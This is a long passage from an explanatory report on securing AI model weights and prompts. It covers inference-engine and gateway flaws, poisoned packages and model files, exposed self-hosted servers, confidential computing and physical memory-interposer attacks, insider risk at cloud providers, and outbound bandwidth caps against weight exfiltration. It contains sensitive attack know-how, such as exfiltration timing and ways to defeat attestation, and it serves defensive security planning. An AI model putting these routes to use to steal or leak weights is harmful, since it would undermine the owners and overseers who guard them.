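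LMDeploy's flaw also drew an attack quickly. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the maintainers published their advisory on 21 April. *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that the first attempt on Sysdig's honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, came 12 hours and 31 minutes later. The intruder tried the metadata service and two internal databases in under eight minutes.

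NEAR AI, which sells private AI services, said that an attacker exploited a flaw of this kind in November 2026. The flaw allowed remote code execution in the company's inference engine, SGLang. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker downloaded account details of about 100 users. On 8 November, the attacker could also have watched requests as one server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. That mode uses confidential computing, which could not hide the data from the engine, where the attacker's code was running.

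### What a missing shell does after a break-in

An attacker who can run code inside the engine on an ordinary server would next open a shell, download tools, search for more credentials and install something that survives a reboot. A locked node blocks most of these steps, so the attacker has to work inside the engine's own process and loses access whenever the node restarts. The attack then takes more skill and time, and the company has more chances to notice it.

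The weights, however, are in the memory of that same process or on accelerators it controls. Code running inside the engine can read them, along with the prompts and KV caches of every user the engine is serving. It may also be able to use the engine's credential to fetch the rest of the model from storage. If the engine is written in Python, an attacker can use the interpreter in place of the missing shell.

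Restarts give limited protection if the flaw that let the attacker in is still there. A company that reboots every node once a day removes the attacker each time, but the attacker can get back in within seconds by sending the same request.

A company therefore needs other controls on the engine. It can leave out unused features, so that a text-only service has no video decoder. It can decode images and video in a separate process that has no access to the weights, much as Apple puts a dedicated process between the network and its engine. Each node can fetch its share of the weights at startup and then discard the credential. Firewalls can restrict a node's outgoing connections to the few systems it needs, which would have blocked most of what the intruder tried on Sysdig's decoy. A cap on outbound data limits how fast an attacker who gets past these controls can steal the weights.

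The company also has to install fixes quickly. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, and that the median full fix took 43 days. That is more than 80 times as long as the interval between LMDeploy's advisory and the first attack on the decoy. A fleet without logins may get fixes sooner, because its engineers already have to repair nodes by building and rolling out a new image. If a release takes four hours, as in the earlier example, and somebody starts at once, they can replace the engine well within twelve hours of the advisory. A company that removes logins without investing in its release pipeline will get fixes later, because nobody can apply a quick fix by hand.

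All these cases concern engines whose source code or documentation anyone can study. The largest AI companies may run private engines or heavily modified public ones. Outsiders know little about the flaws in such engines, and fewer people search for them, whether to report or exploit them. But the advantage of secrecy may be shrinking. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predate the recent surge in the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. Software flaws may therefore already start more than 31% of breaches.

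Gateways are exposed in the same way. On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point published two flaws in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*, anyone with an ordinary account could have gained administrative control of the gateway, and might then have stolen the keys it holds or run code on it. One flaw was a missing permission check. Removing shells from the serving nodes does not prevent this kind of attack.

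### Poisoned software

LiteLLM had already suffered a different sort of attack on 24 March 2026, when a group that researchers call TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*.

The attackers uploaded the two LiteLLM versions with credentials stolen from a maintainer's account, and neither version ever appeared in the project's official source repository, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack Part 2* (2026). VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that the company behind LiteLLM traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner in its release pipeline that the same group had tampered with earlier.

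The hidden code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. It could spread through a Kubernetes cluster by creating privileged pods, and it installed a service that contacted the attackers' server for further instructions (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*). Installing the second version was enough to trigger the code (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). PyPI blocked the package within hours.

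Image signing would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack at an AI company that used LiteLLM in its serving software and whose build system fetched the newest version of every outside package. If the company had built an image on the morning of the attack, the malicious code would have run on the build machine during installation and collected any credentials it found there. The build system would then have put the package into the image and signed it, and every node would have found the signature valid and started the image.

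A locked node would still have hindered part of the attack. It holds no SSH keys to steal, and its read-only files and signed program list would probably have stopped the attackers' service from installing itself. A cluster rule against privileged pods would have kept the attack from spreading. But the poisoned package would have run as an approved part of the serving software, with access to whatever that software could read.

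A second approver would have seen only a single line raising LiteLLM's version number, so the company also has to control how outside code gets into the build. It can list every package with its exact hash, so that a new version enters only when somebody deliberately changes the list. It can also wait a week or two before adopting any release that does not fix an urgent flaw. Waiting even one day would have been enough with LiteLLM, but a week or two might not have been enough with XZ, whose poisoned releases went unnoticed for weeks.

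Building packages from the project's own repository would also have avoided the two LiteLLM versions. For XZ, it would have left out the script that activated the backdoor, which was only in the packaged release files. However, Freund found most of the harmful code in the repository, disguised as test data. A supplier's signature offers less protection than either. Liguori (2024) observed in *Re*, a reply to Freund's report, that the person behind the backdoor clearly had access to the signing key.

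The company should secure its build machines as strictly as its nodes. Build machines need few credentials and almost no internet access, and a scanner that examines the code does not need permission to publish it. RAND's SL3 advice to minimize outside code near the weights also helps, because a package that the company does not use cannot compromise its image.

Signatures also depend on the software that checks them. In April 2026, researchers reported that the Windows updater for Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own computer, had a signature check that did nothing (NewMaxx, 2026). Combined with a second flaw, this could let an attacker run code on the user's machine unnoticed.

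### Poisoned model files

Model files can also carry an attack, as Kroll's tests on TorchServe showed. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2026), records a case in vLLM from June 2026. vLLM's developers had written a safety check on part of a model's configuration in a form that Python skips when it runs in an optimised mode. An attacker could publish a malicious model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and run code on any server that loaded it in that mode.

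A signed image usually does not protect against malicious model files. Weights are very large and change on a different schedule from the software, so companies tend to store them separately and load them when the engine starts. The company therefore has to sign the model files too and have the node check them before loading. It can also choose a file format that holds only numbers and no code. The risk is smaller for an AI company that serves only its own models than for a hosting service that runs whatever its customers upload.

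### Self-hosted servers that anyone can reach

Everything so far assumes that a fleet's engines sit behind a gateway that checks who is calling. Many people who run models themselves have no such gateway. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, as Red Sky Alliance's *Silent Brothers* explains.

Over 293 days of scanning, the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026). About 23,000 of these hosts, or 13%, formed a persistent core that accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the hosts allowed tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other systems on a user's instructions.

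Other scans also found many exposed servers, though their totals differ. The security company Cyera put the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of various kinds, only 2% of which required credentials before answering a web request. Mysterium and Cyera both sell security products, and a reachable server has not necessarily been attacked.

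Removing shell access from these machines would achieve very little, because strangers can already use them without logging in. If the host allows tool calling, a stranger may be able to get the model to run commands, which amounts to interactive administrative access if the commands run with enough privilege. The weights are usually free to download, but the owner could lose computing power, stored keys and the privacy of other users' conversations. Cyera found a flaw that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory, including conversations. The fix had come out in February, but the release notes did not mark it as a security update, so owners had little reason to install it quickly. Requiring credentials, or switching the setting back, would protect most of these owners better than any change to how they log in themselves.

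### Routes and remedies

| Route | Effect of removing administrative access | Control for what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials of an administrator | Large, if no single account can restore the login | Two approvals for releases and permission changes; multi-factor authentication; fewer accounts that can read weights in storage |
| Flaw in the login service | Closes the route on the nodes | The same removal on control-plane machines |
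| Flaw in the inference engine | Slows the attacker but leaves weights and prompts readable | Fast patching; a separate process for untrusted input; restricted connections; outbound bandwidth limits |
| Flaw in the gateway | None | Fast patching; permission checks; prompts that the gateway cannot decrypt |
| Poisoned software package | Small, mostly by stopping it from spreading or surviving a restart | Exact hashes for every package; a delay before adopting releases; isolated build machines |
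| Poisoned model file | Small, for the same reason | Signed model files; formats that hold only numbers |
| Server open to the internet without authentication | Almost none | Credentials for every request; a network setting that keeps strangers out |

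## Physical access, hardware management and confidential computing

Removing logins from the operating system does not stop people from reaching weights or prompts by routes that bypass it. These routes include the hypervisor underneath the operating system on rented nodes, the management controller on the board of nearly every server, and physical access when a technician opens the case to fix a failed part.

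### Access from below the operating system

The hypervisor allocates physical memory to its virtual machines, and on an ordinary cloud server it can also read that memory. Providers use this ability legitimately, for example to move a customer's machine to another host before maintenance. But a member of the provider's staff who controls the host can also save a running virtual machine's memory to a file, including the engine's credentials, the prompts it was handling and any weights on their way to the accelerators. The software inside could detect a short pause at most, and the AI company's own logs would not record the copying. AWS says that nobody can do this on its Nitro hosts because it has removed administrative access from the layer beneath its customers' virtual machines.

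The management controller has its own processor, network connection and accounts. An administrator can usually use it to switch the server off and on, see its screen, type on its keyboard, install firmware, and start the machine from a disk image on another computer. Removing SSH from the node leaves all of these functions in place. Secure boot blocks unsigned disk images, but someone who can change the firmware settings may be able to turn it off. On some boards the controller also shares an internal bus with the accelerators, and a compromised controller might read memory directly over that bus.

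A company can't simply remove the controller, because the control plane may need it to reboot a node that has stopped responding. The company can instead put the controllers on a separate network, disable their remote screen and remote disk functions, and require two approvals for new firmware. Under the test for removal set out earlier, everyone with an account on a controller counts as someone who could regain access. When the company rents its servers, those people work for the cloud provider, and the company can't vet or dismiss them.

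A technician can take a drive, a memory module or a whole server. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless if the key isn't on it. Memory is harder to protect because the chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, and they hold the most valuable data while the server is running.

### How confidential computing protects a running node

Processors ordinarily write data to main memory unencrypted, where any sufficiently privileged software can read it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory, using a key that it never reveals to software. The hypervisor still chooses which physical memory a virtual machine gets, but if it reads that memory it finds only ciphertext. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or enclave, and the processor disables debugging tools that could look inside it. Intel's SGX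 protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

The accelerators need protection too, because they hold the weights most of the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs. Each GPU starts in a confidential mode, and all traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs, is encrypted. The GPU releases the session keys only after attestation has verified what both the virtual machine and the GPU are running. The host therefore cannot read the weights, prompts, KV caches or answers at any stage.

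The company stores its weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server, because encryption does little if a host can get the key just by requesting it. To get the key, a node must send a remote attestation, a statement signed by its hardware about the software it has loaded. The key server releases the key only if that software is an approved image. Anyone who can get an image onto the approved list can therefore read the weights.

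Confidential computing protects the image from everything outside it, but it does not make the image's contents safe. If an approved image includes an SSH service, an engineer can still log in inside the protected environment and read the weights. It also does not limit the damage from a flaw in the inference engine, as the breach at NEAR AI showed.

### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model using confidential computing. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, sells security services to AI companies.

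The design assumes three parties that do not trust one another. The model's owner wants to keep the weights from the cloud provider and the users. The user wants to keep prompts and answers from the owner and the provider. The provider wants to assure them both that it cannot read either's data. Inference needs the weights and prompts unencrypted, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough at this scale.

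The provider has to guarantee that the hardware isolates the protected environment and that nobody has stolen the key that signs attestations. It can also restrict its own staff, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that blocking them from customers' virtual machines isn't enough, because anyone with access to the provider's administration interfaces can still shut down or duplicate a service, or reconfigure it, including its security policies.

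Some accelerators can decrypt data inside their own memory. The key that decrypts the weights can then go only to the accelerator, and the processor's software passes along data it cannot read. Alternatively, a protected environment on the processor can decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the accelerator, so both chips need protection. If the accelerator has no such features, the company can attach it to a protected environment on the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

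The weights reach the protected environment in seven steps:

1. The owner encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage.
2. Developers build a loader, a program that contains no secrets and can run many different models. The build process records the image's hash.
3. The provider's host starts this image in a protected environment, which can communicate with the outside only through one predefined channel to the host.
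4. The loader copies in the encrypted weights and creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
5. It sends the key server an attestation that includes the public key.
6. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key so that only the holder of the private key can read it, and sends it back through the host.
7. The loader decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

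The user's device can send prompts in a similar way, by checking the attestation and encrypting each prompt to the environment's public key. A simpler version, in which the provider decrypts the prompts and passes them on, still protects the weights but lets the provider read the prompts.

The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest choice of key server. But someone who takes over the owner's administrator account with that provider could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's policy to give himself access, and decrypt them without attacking the protected hardware. The provider could also bypass the policy, because it runs the key service.

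The owner can instead run a key server on its own machine, but must then protect the keys and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider hard engineering. The owner can also put the key server inside a protected environment, so that the key is never unencrypted anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. Such a server is awkward to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key whenever they restart.

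If one person acting alone can edit the key server's policy, that person can restore administrative access, so the company needs dual authorization for policy changes as well as for releases. It also has to revoke approval of old images. Otherwise an attacker can start a retired image with a known flaw, let it obtain the key, and break into it. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a node has to load the weights.

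The design covers only inference. Unless the company trains the model inside a protected environment, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists when training ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready. Encrypted weights are still worth stealing, since a thief can keep them until someone leaks the key or breaks the encryption.

When Anthropic announced the report, it said it was "researching and building" such technology, which does not establish that any Claude model runs this way. Protections also vary by chip. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs. If that is right, a thief could target the weights on whichever chips protect them least.

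### The physical attacks of 2025

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control the host, the network and the storage. They list physical access among the risks inherent in the hardware and say some of these risks may fall outside the threat model of confidential inference. In the months after their report, academic researchers published three attacks that exploit physical access. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

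*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to how current server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the processor produces the same ciphertext both times. An observer of the traffic can't decrypt it directly, but can recognise repeats and sometimes work out what they stand for. WireTap and TEE.fail use this to recover secret keys. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and change protected data.

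| Attack | Access needed | Stated cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Memory slots, plus control of the operating system's kernel | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors |
| Battering RAM | Memory slots, plus privileged access to the host's software | Under €50 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Memory slots, plus control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; indirectly, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |

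The cost range for WireTap and Battering RAM comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). The figure for Battering RAM alone comes from KU Leuven, where some of its developers work. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts.

The chip makers do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel says that its memory encryption is not designed to protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, and it does not plan to assign them CVE numbers. It says an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives further protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail,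 for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer on memory aliasing, the type of attack to which Battering RAM belongs.

The chip makers' position is consistent with what they promised, but many customers probably took "even the cloud provider can't read your data" to cover the provider's technicians. RAND's requirements for its two highest levels are stricter. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the protected environment must be secured against physical attack, so a company cannot meet them with these processors alone.

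In the worst result of TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a false statement that any computer was running approved software in a protected environment. They could also pass NVIDIA's check while running GPU workloads without protection, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own.

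An attacker who can extract a processor's attestation key may not have to enter the company's data centre. Suppose a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights to any genuine Intel processor running the approved image. A thief could buy a server with one of these processors, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to impersonate one of the company's nodes. He would still need the encrypted weights and a network route to the key server.

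To prevent this, the key server has to check that a machine belongs to the company, as well as that it runs one of the company's images. Intel says a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying the certificates it holds for them. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a processor is in a secure cloud site, or accept only processors on a list. Apple's ledger of its Google Cloud hardware can serve the same purpose.

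### How much protection a guarded building gives

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, because somebody has to install a device by hand. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, agrees that a random attacker can't walk into a Google data centre and start attaching devices. But it says that the building's security is the only thing protecting the attestation keys, and that someone with brief access, perhaps through an insider, could carry out the attack cheaply in about 15 minutes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account that says it takes three minutes.

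Brief physical access to a server attracts little suspicion at the largest AI data centres, where hardware fails so often that technicians routinely open servers to replace parts such as memory modules. The TEE.fail attack, however, requires measuring equipment on a running server, which cameras or a colleague would be more likely to notice than a swapped part.

The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, which is the host's kernel if the target is a protected virtual machine. A technician who can open the case usually has no account on the host, and the engineers who do usually work in another building. If the provider has removed its own logins and locked the host's boot process, the technician needs an accomplice who can change the host's software. In this case, removing administrative access protects confidential computing against a hardware weakness. The protection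 is much weaker if the technician can take the server away, because she then has time to install her own host system. The key server should therefore stop recognising a machine as soon as it leaves its rack.

### Successors and fixes in 2026

Software updates can't fix the encryption that these attacks exploit. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out a microcode update, which would correct the processor's internal instructions, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* likewise says a fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because they varied the encryption with every write. Server chips omit this feature so that they can protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of about 512 megabytes.

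Judging by its full title, *TEE Anchor* proposes "organizational endorsement" instead of a new chip, meaning that an organisation vouches for particular protected machines. That would protect against a thief who extracts a key at home, but not against a technician inside the organisation.

Attacks that need no physical access are more troubling, because the vendors' exclusion doesn't cover them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret each chip uses to derive its attestation signing key. The chip combines that secret with its firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can probably also produce the key of a fully updated machine. Milan dates from 2021, and the attack does not show that newer generations have the same flaw. But a company that accepts attestations from Milan servers can't fully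 rely on them, even if the servers are kept in a guarded room.

A hostile host can also learn some information without decrypting anything. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research software that runs on the host and traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine is using. AMD regards such techniques as known and outside its threat model, and advises developers to write code whose memory use does not depend on secrets. This is practical for a short encryption routine but much harder for an inference engine. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several earlier flaws, including HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

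Vendors fix some flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a firmware flaw that requires physical access, for which AMD began releasing updates in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence. A key server can then refuse machines whose attestation shows old firmware, but this check is reliable only if nobody has stolen the key that signs the attestation.

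### Accelerators that protect themselves

NVIDIA's newest confidential GPUs inherit some of these weaknesses. According to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment on the main processor. If an attacker defeats that environment, the GPU cannot block the host on its own. The GPU attestations that Chuang and colleagues borrowed are consistent with this concern, because they passed NVIDIA's check on a machine whose processor-side protection was fake. Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

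In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that can block the host from accessing their memory, whatever the host's software does. Data would be encrypted at its origin, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the main processor. Because commercial chips take years to design, they urge AI companies to press vendors for these features while new architectures are still being planned.

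They also want tamper protection for the accelerator's cores and for the memory where data is unencrypted. Tamper protection usually means hardware that detects an attempt to open or probe it and then erases its keys. It is more useful on an accelerator than on a server's case, because technicians have to open the case for ordinary repairs. According to Gekker and colleagues, the specialists in *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities for AI security and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

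Until such hardware exists, protection depends more on the building's physical security. Under the SL5 draft, entrances have double doors that admit one person at a time, and the racks that process protected models have shielded enclosures. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and the two-person rule applies to them as well. Like dual approval for releases, this rule is meant to stop one dishonest person from acting alone, since a technician can't attach a device while an honest colleague is watching.

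### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

After Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their report, a critic argued online that Anthropic was breaking its own safety policy. The 2025 version of that policy committed the company to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, among others. Anthropic sends its weights to cloud providers, which run Claude in their own data centres. The critic argued that a senior executive at one of these providers could steal the weights by manipulating an inference server's hardware until it wrote them out, or by reading them from the memory bus. The critic said that defending a machine against someone with unlimited physical access is close to impossible, because the weights have to be decrypted at some point.

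He also cited the report as evidence, since it sets out changes that cloud providers would have to make so that the model's owner need not trust them. He thought Anthropic would hardly have called for those changes if they were already in place. He offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would judge the weights vulnerable to such an insider.

Others replied that the critic had asserted this without analysis. A provider that falls short of the ideal may still have other controls that reduce the risk, and he had not said which of them would fail. One respondent believed that the weights already ran in a locked-down protected environment that received keys only as needed, inside buildings designed to resist insiders. The same providers run Top Secret systems for the US government, which suggests that they know how to guard against their own staff. The critic answered that, as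 far as he knew, Claude ran in ordinary data centres rather than the classified ones. He added that he was objecting to Anthropic promising more than it did, not to weakness in its defences.

The attacks of 2025 support the critic's technical claim. An executive who could order a technician to open a server and an engineer to change its host software would have everything TEE.fail requires, and the equipment would cost less than a good laptop. The two-person rule gives little protection when both people report to the executive attempting the theft. The respondents were right that the critic had no direct evidence about Anthropic's arrangements with its providers. But the respondent who described a protected environment was also guessing, and Anthropic said it was still building the technology, which makes his guess less likely to hold for every deployment.

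Whether there was a breach also depends on how the policy classifies such an executive. He is not one of Anthropic's "internal employees", a group named in the 2025 policy, but he could count as part of a corporate espionage team. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the charge of a broken promise applies to wording no longer in force. The rewrite doesn't change the risk from the provider's staff, which depends on the machines and the contracts.

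### Which attackers each measure stops

| Attacker | Logins removed only | Confidential computing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's engineer with a login | Stopped, if she can't restore access alone | Not stopped if the approved image accepts logins | Stopped, if she can't restore access alone |
| Cloud provider's host administrator | Not stopped | Mostly stopped, apart from flaws and side channels | Mostly stopped |
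| Someone who controls the management controller | Not stopped | Mostly stopped from reading data, but can shut the node down | The same |
| Technician who steals a memory module | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Technician with an interposer | Not stopped | Not reliably stopped | Needs an accomplice if the provider has locked the host too |
| Outsider with an attestation key from his own server | No key server to deceive | Stopped only if the key server accepts listed machines alone | The same |
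| Attacker who exploits the inference engine | Slowed | Not stopped | Slowed |
| Anyone who can approve an image alone | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A company that owns its servers and employs its own technicians should probably remove logins first, because its engineers are the largest group with access and confidential computing does not restrain them if the image still has a login. A company that rents servers also has to guard against the provider's staff, who keep their access when the company removes its own engineers' logins. To restrict them, it needs confidential computing, a key server that the provider doesn't control, and a list of the specific machines allowed to receive the key.

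## Weights leaving through permitted outputs, and limits on outbound traffic

Nearly all the thefts described so far end with moving the weights off the company's network. An engineer with a shell, a stranger who has broken into the inference engine and the author of a poisoned package all have to send out the same very large file. An outbound bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave a group of servers in a given time. It slows all of these thieves equally, even if every login restriction has failed.

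The table gives illustrative arithmetic for a model with 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) of weights. The speeds are round numbers, not any company's actual figures, and the last two rows assume 4 bytes per token.

| What leaves the servers | Speed | Time to carry 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, over an open link | 10 Gbit/s | About 13 minutes |
| Anything, under a cap | 10 Mbit/s | About 9 days |
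| Anything, under a tighter cap | 1 Mbit/s | About 3 months |
| Answers, at 100,000 tokens a second | 3.2 Mbit/s | About 29 days |
| Answers, at 10 million tokens a second | 320 Mbit/s | About 7 hours |

The last two rows show where the method stops working. A company that sells answers can't cap outbound traffic below the rate at which it sends them. At 10 million tokens a second, a thief who could replace the answers with weights would have the whole model within a working day.

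The thief can also shrink the file first by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. This cuts the size to a quarter and the transfer time from nine days to a little over two, though the model usually loses some quality.

### Making the cap hold

The cap has to apply to the servers' combined outbound traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own cap of 10 Mbit/s, together they could send 100 Gbit/s and finish in 80 seconds.

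The cap also has to cover every outbound route, because a thief will look for one the company missed. These routes include logs, backups, the management controllers' network and the links that copy weights to other sites.

Anyone who can edit a firewall's settings can raise a traffic cap set there, so those people belong on the company's list of people who could get at the weights, and changes to the cap should need two approvals. A slow cable or network port is harder to tamper with, because someone has to go to the building and replace it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, also points out that a cable's capacity rules out large thefts through it even when somebody breaks the security rules.

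A cap on outbound traffic only slows a theft, so the company still has to notice it before the thief finishes. Linwei Ding took documents from Google for about eleven months. In that time, a thief limited to 1 Mbit/s could take three terabytes. The company can look for theft by comparing the data that leaves its servers with the answers its customers received and investigating any excess. This is easier if the servers send bare text, since many services wrap each streamed token in a much longer message.

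### When the answers outweigh the model

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on a cap of this kind. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave each Weight Enclave, so that theft would take too long to be worthwhile even if nobody detected it. This requires the protected model to be substantially larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary; otherwise, the company needs other controls. The draft doesn't set specific speeds, because they depend on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

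An internal research network can probably meet that condition, but a popular public service may not. Rinberg and colleagues write that inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. In their example, the model is 1 terabyte and the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day, so the permitted traffic could carry the whole model out in about a day.

A company can improve the ratio by dividing its servers into clusters and giving each cluster its own cap. For example, the 10 million tokens a second in the table's last row could be split among a hundred clusters that each send 100,000. A thief inside one cluster would then need 29 days instead of seven hours. Separate caps help against an engineer whose access covers a single cluster, but they do little against a poisoned image or a flaw in the engine, which could give the thief all hundred clusters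 at once.

Thiergart and colleagues also suggest sending less data out. A company can move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the "thinking tokens" that a model writes while working towards an answer, or release only the plan of an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. That would be a serious burden for a company that trains one model across several sites, and the draft's only workaround, which is speculative, is for the sites to synchronise once a day by exchanging drives.

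### What Anthropic has said about its limits

Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. It listed these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights, Anthropic's security systems can block the traffic. The company expected the limits to become low enough in time to make it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network. The announcement gave no figure for the limits then in force.

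Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the longer report published alongside, describes the control as experimental. It says the company may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and treats the control as a step towards that. Anthropic also reported that the work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could set a limit.

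Anthropic promised to guard against "basic" insiders, which the report defines as employees with neither standing nor time-limited access to systems that process weights. Anyone who could log in to a serving node, or request a temporary login, counted as a "sophisticated" insider and was out of scope. A bandwidth limit would also slow a sophisticated insider, but Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 protections would stop one.

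### One-way links and facilities built for few users

A data diode is a network link that carries data in only one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no hardware for sending light back, so no software setting can reverse it. Ordinary network protocols require the receiver to confirm each message, so engineers have to use special ones that repeat data or add error correction.

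Diodes help remove administrative access because a remote shell needs traffic in both directions. If a node's logs leave through a diode, an attacker can't send commands back along the same link. If new weights and software arrive through a diode pointing inwards, nothing can leave that way. Inference still needs a path in for prompts and a path out for answers. A diode doesn't limit how much data flows in its permitted direction, so the path for answers still needs a cap on volume.

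Diodes are central to the fixed-software inference data centres that RAND proposed in August 2026. The design also divides each facility into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proofs to check the protocols by which they exchange data. RAND says that companies or governments could build such facilities today with proven technologies, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. It also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so the claim rests on engineering analysis rather than a working site.

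Comer (RAND) and Young explain the reasoning behind a similar design in their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with the losses that an operator most needs to avoid, removed every step and feature they could, and then worked out the remaining constraints. Their data centre has no networking, runs fixed software, needs minimal staff on site, and provides intermittent service to users who can tolerate delay. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit.

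The uses for which RAND recommends its design, such as national security and emergency response, are likely to satisfy the condition in the SL5 draft because a small group of users reads little text. If 1,000 analysts each receive 20,000 tokens a day, the total is 80 megabytes a day, and a terabyte would take about 34 years to send out at that rate. A consumer chatbot with hundreds of millions of users sends out far too much text for this to hold, and its users will not wait for answers to be released in batches.

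In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government pay for small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, he says, these facilities could also house models that turn out after training to need the highest protection. He also wants throughput limits on interfaces to the weights, including those that a company's own staff use.

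### Checking answers for hidden data

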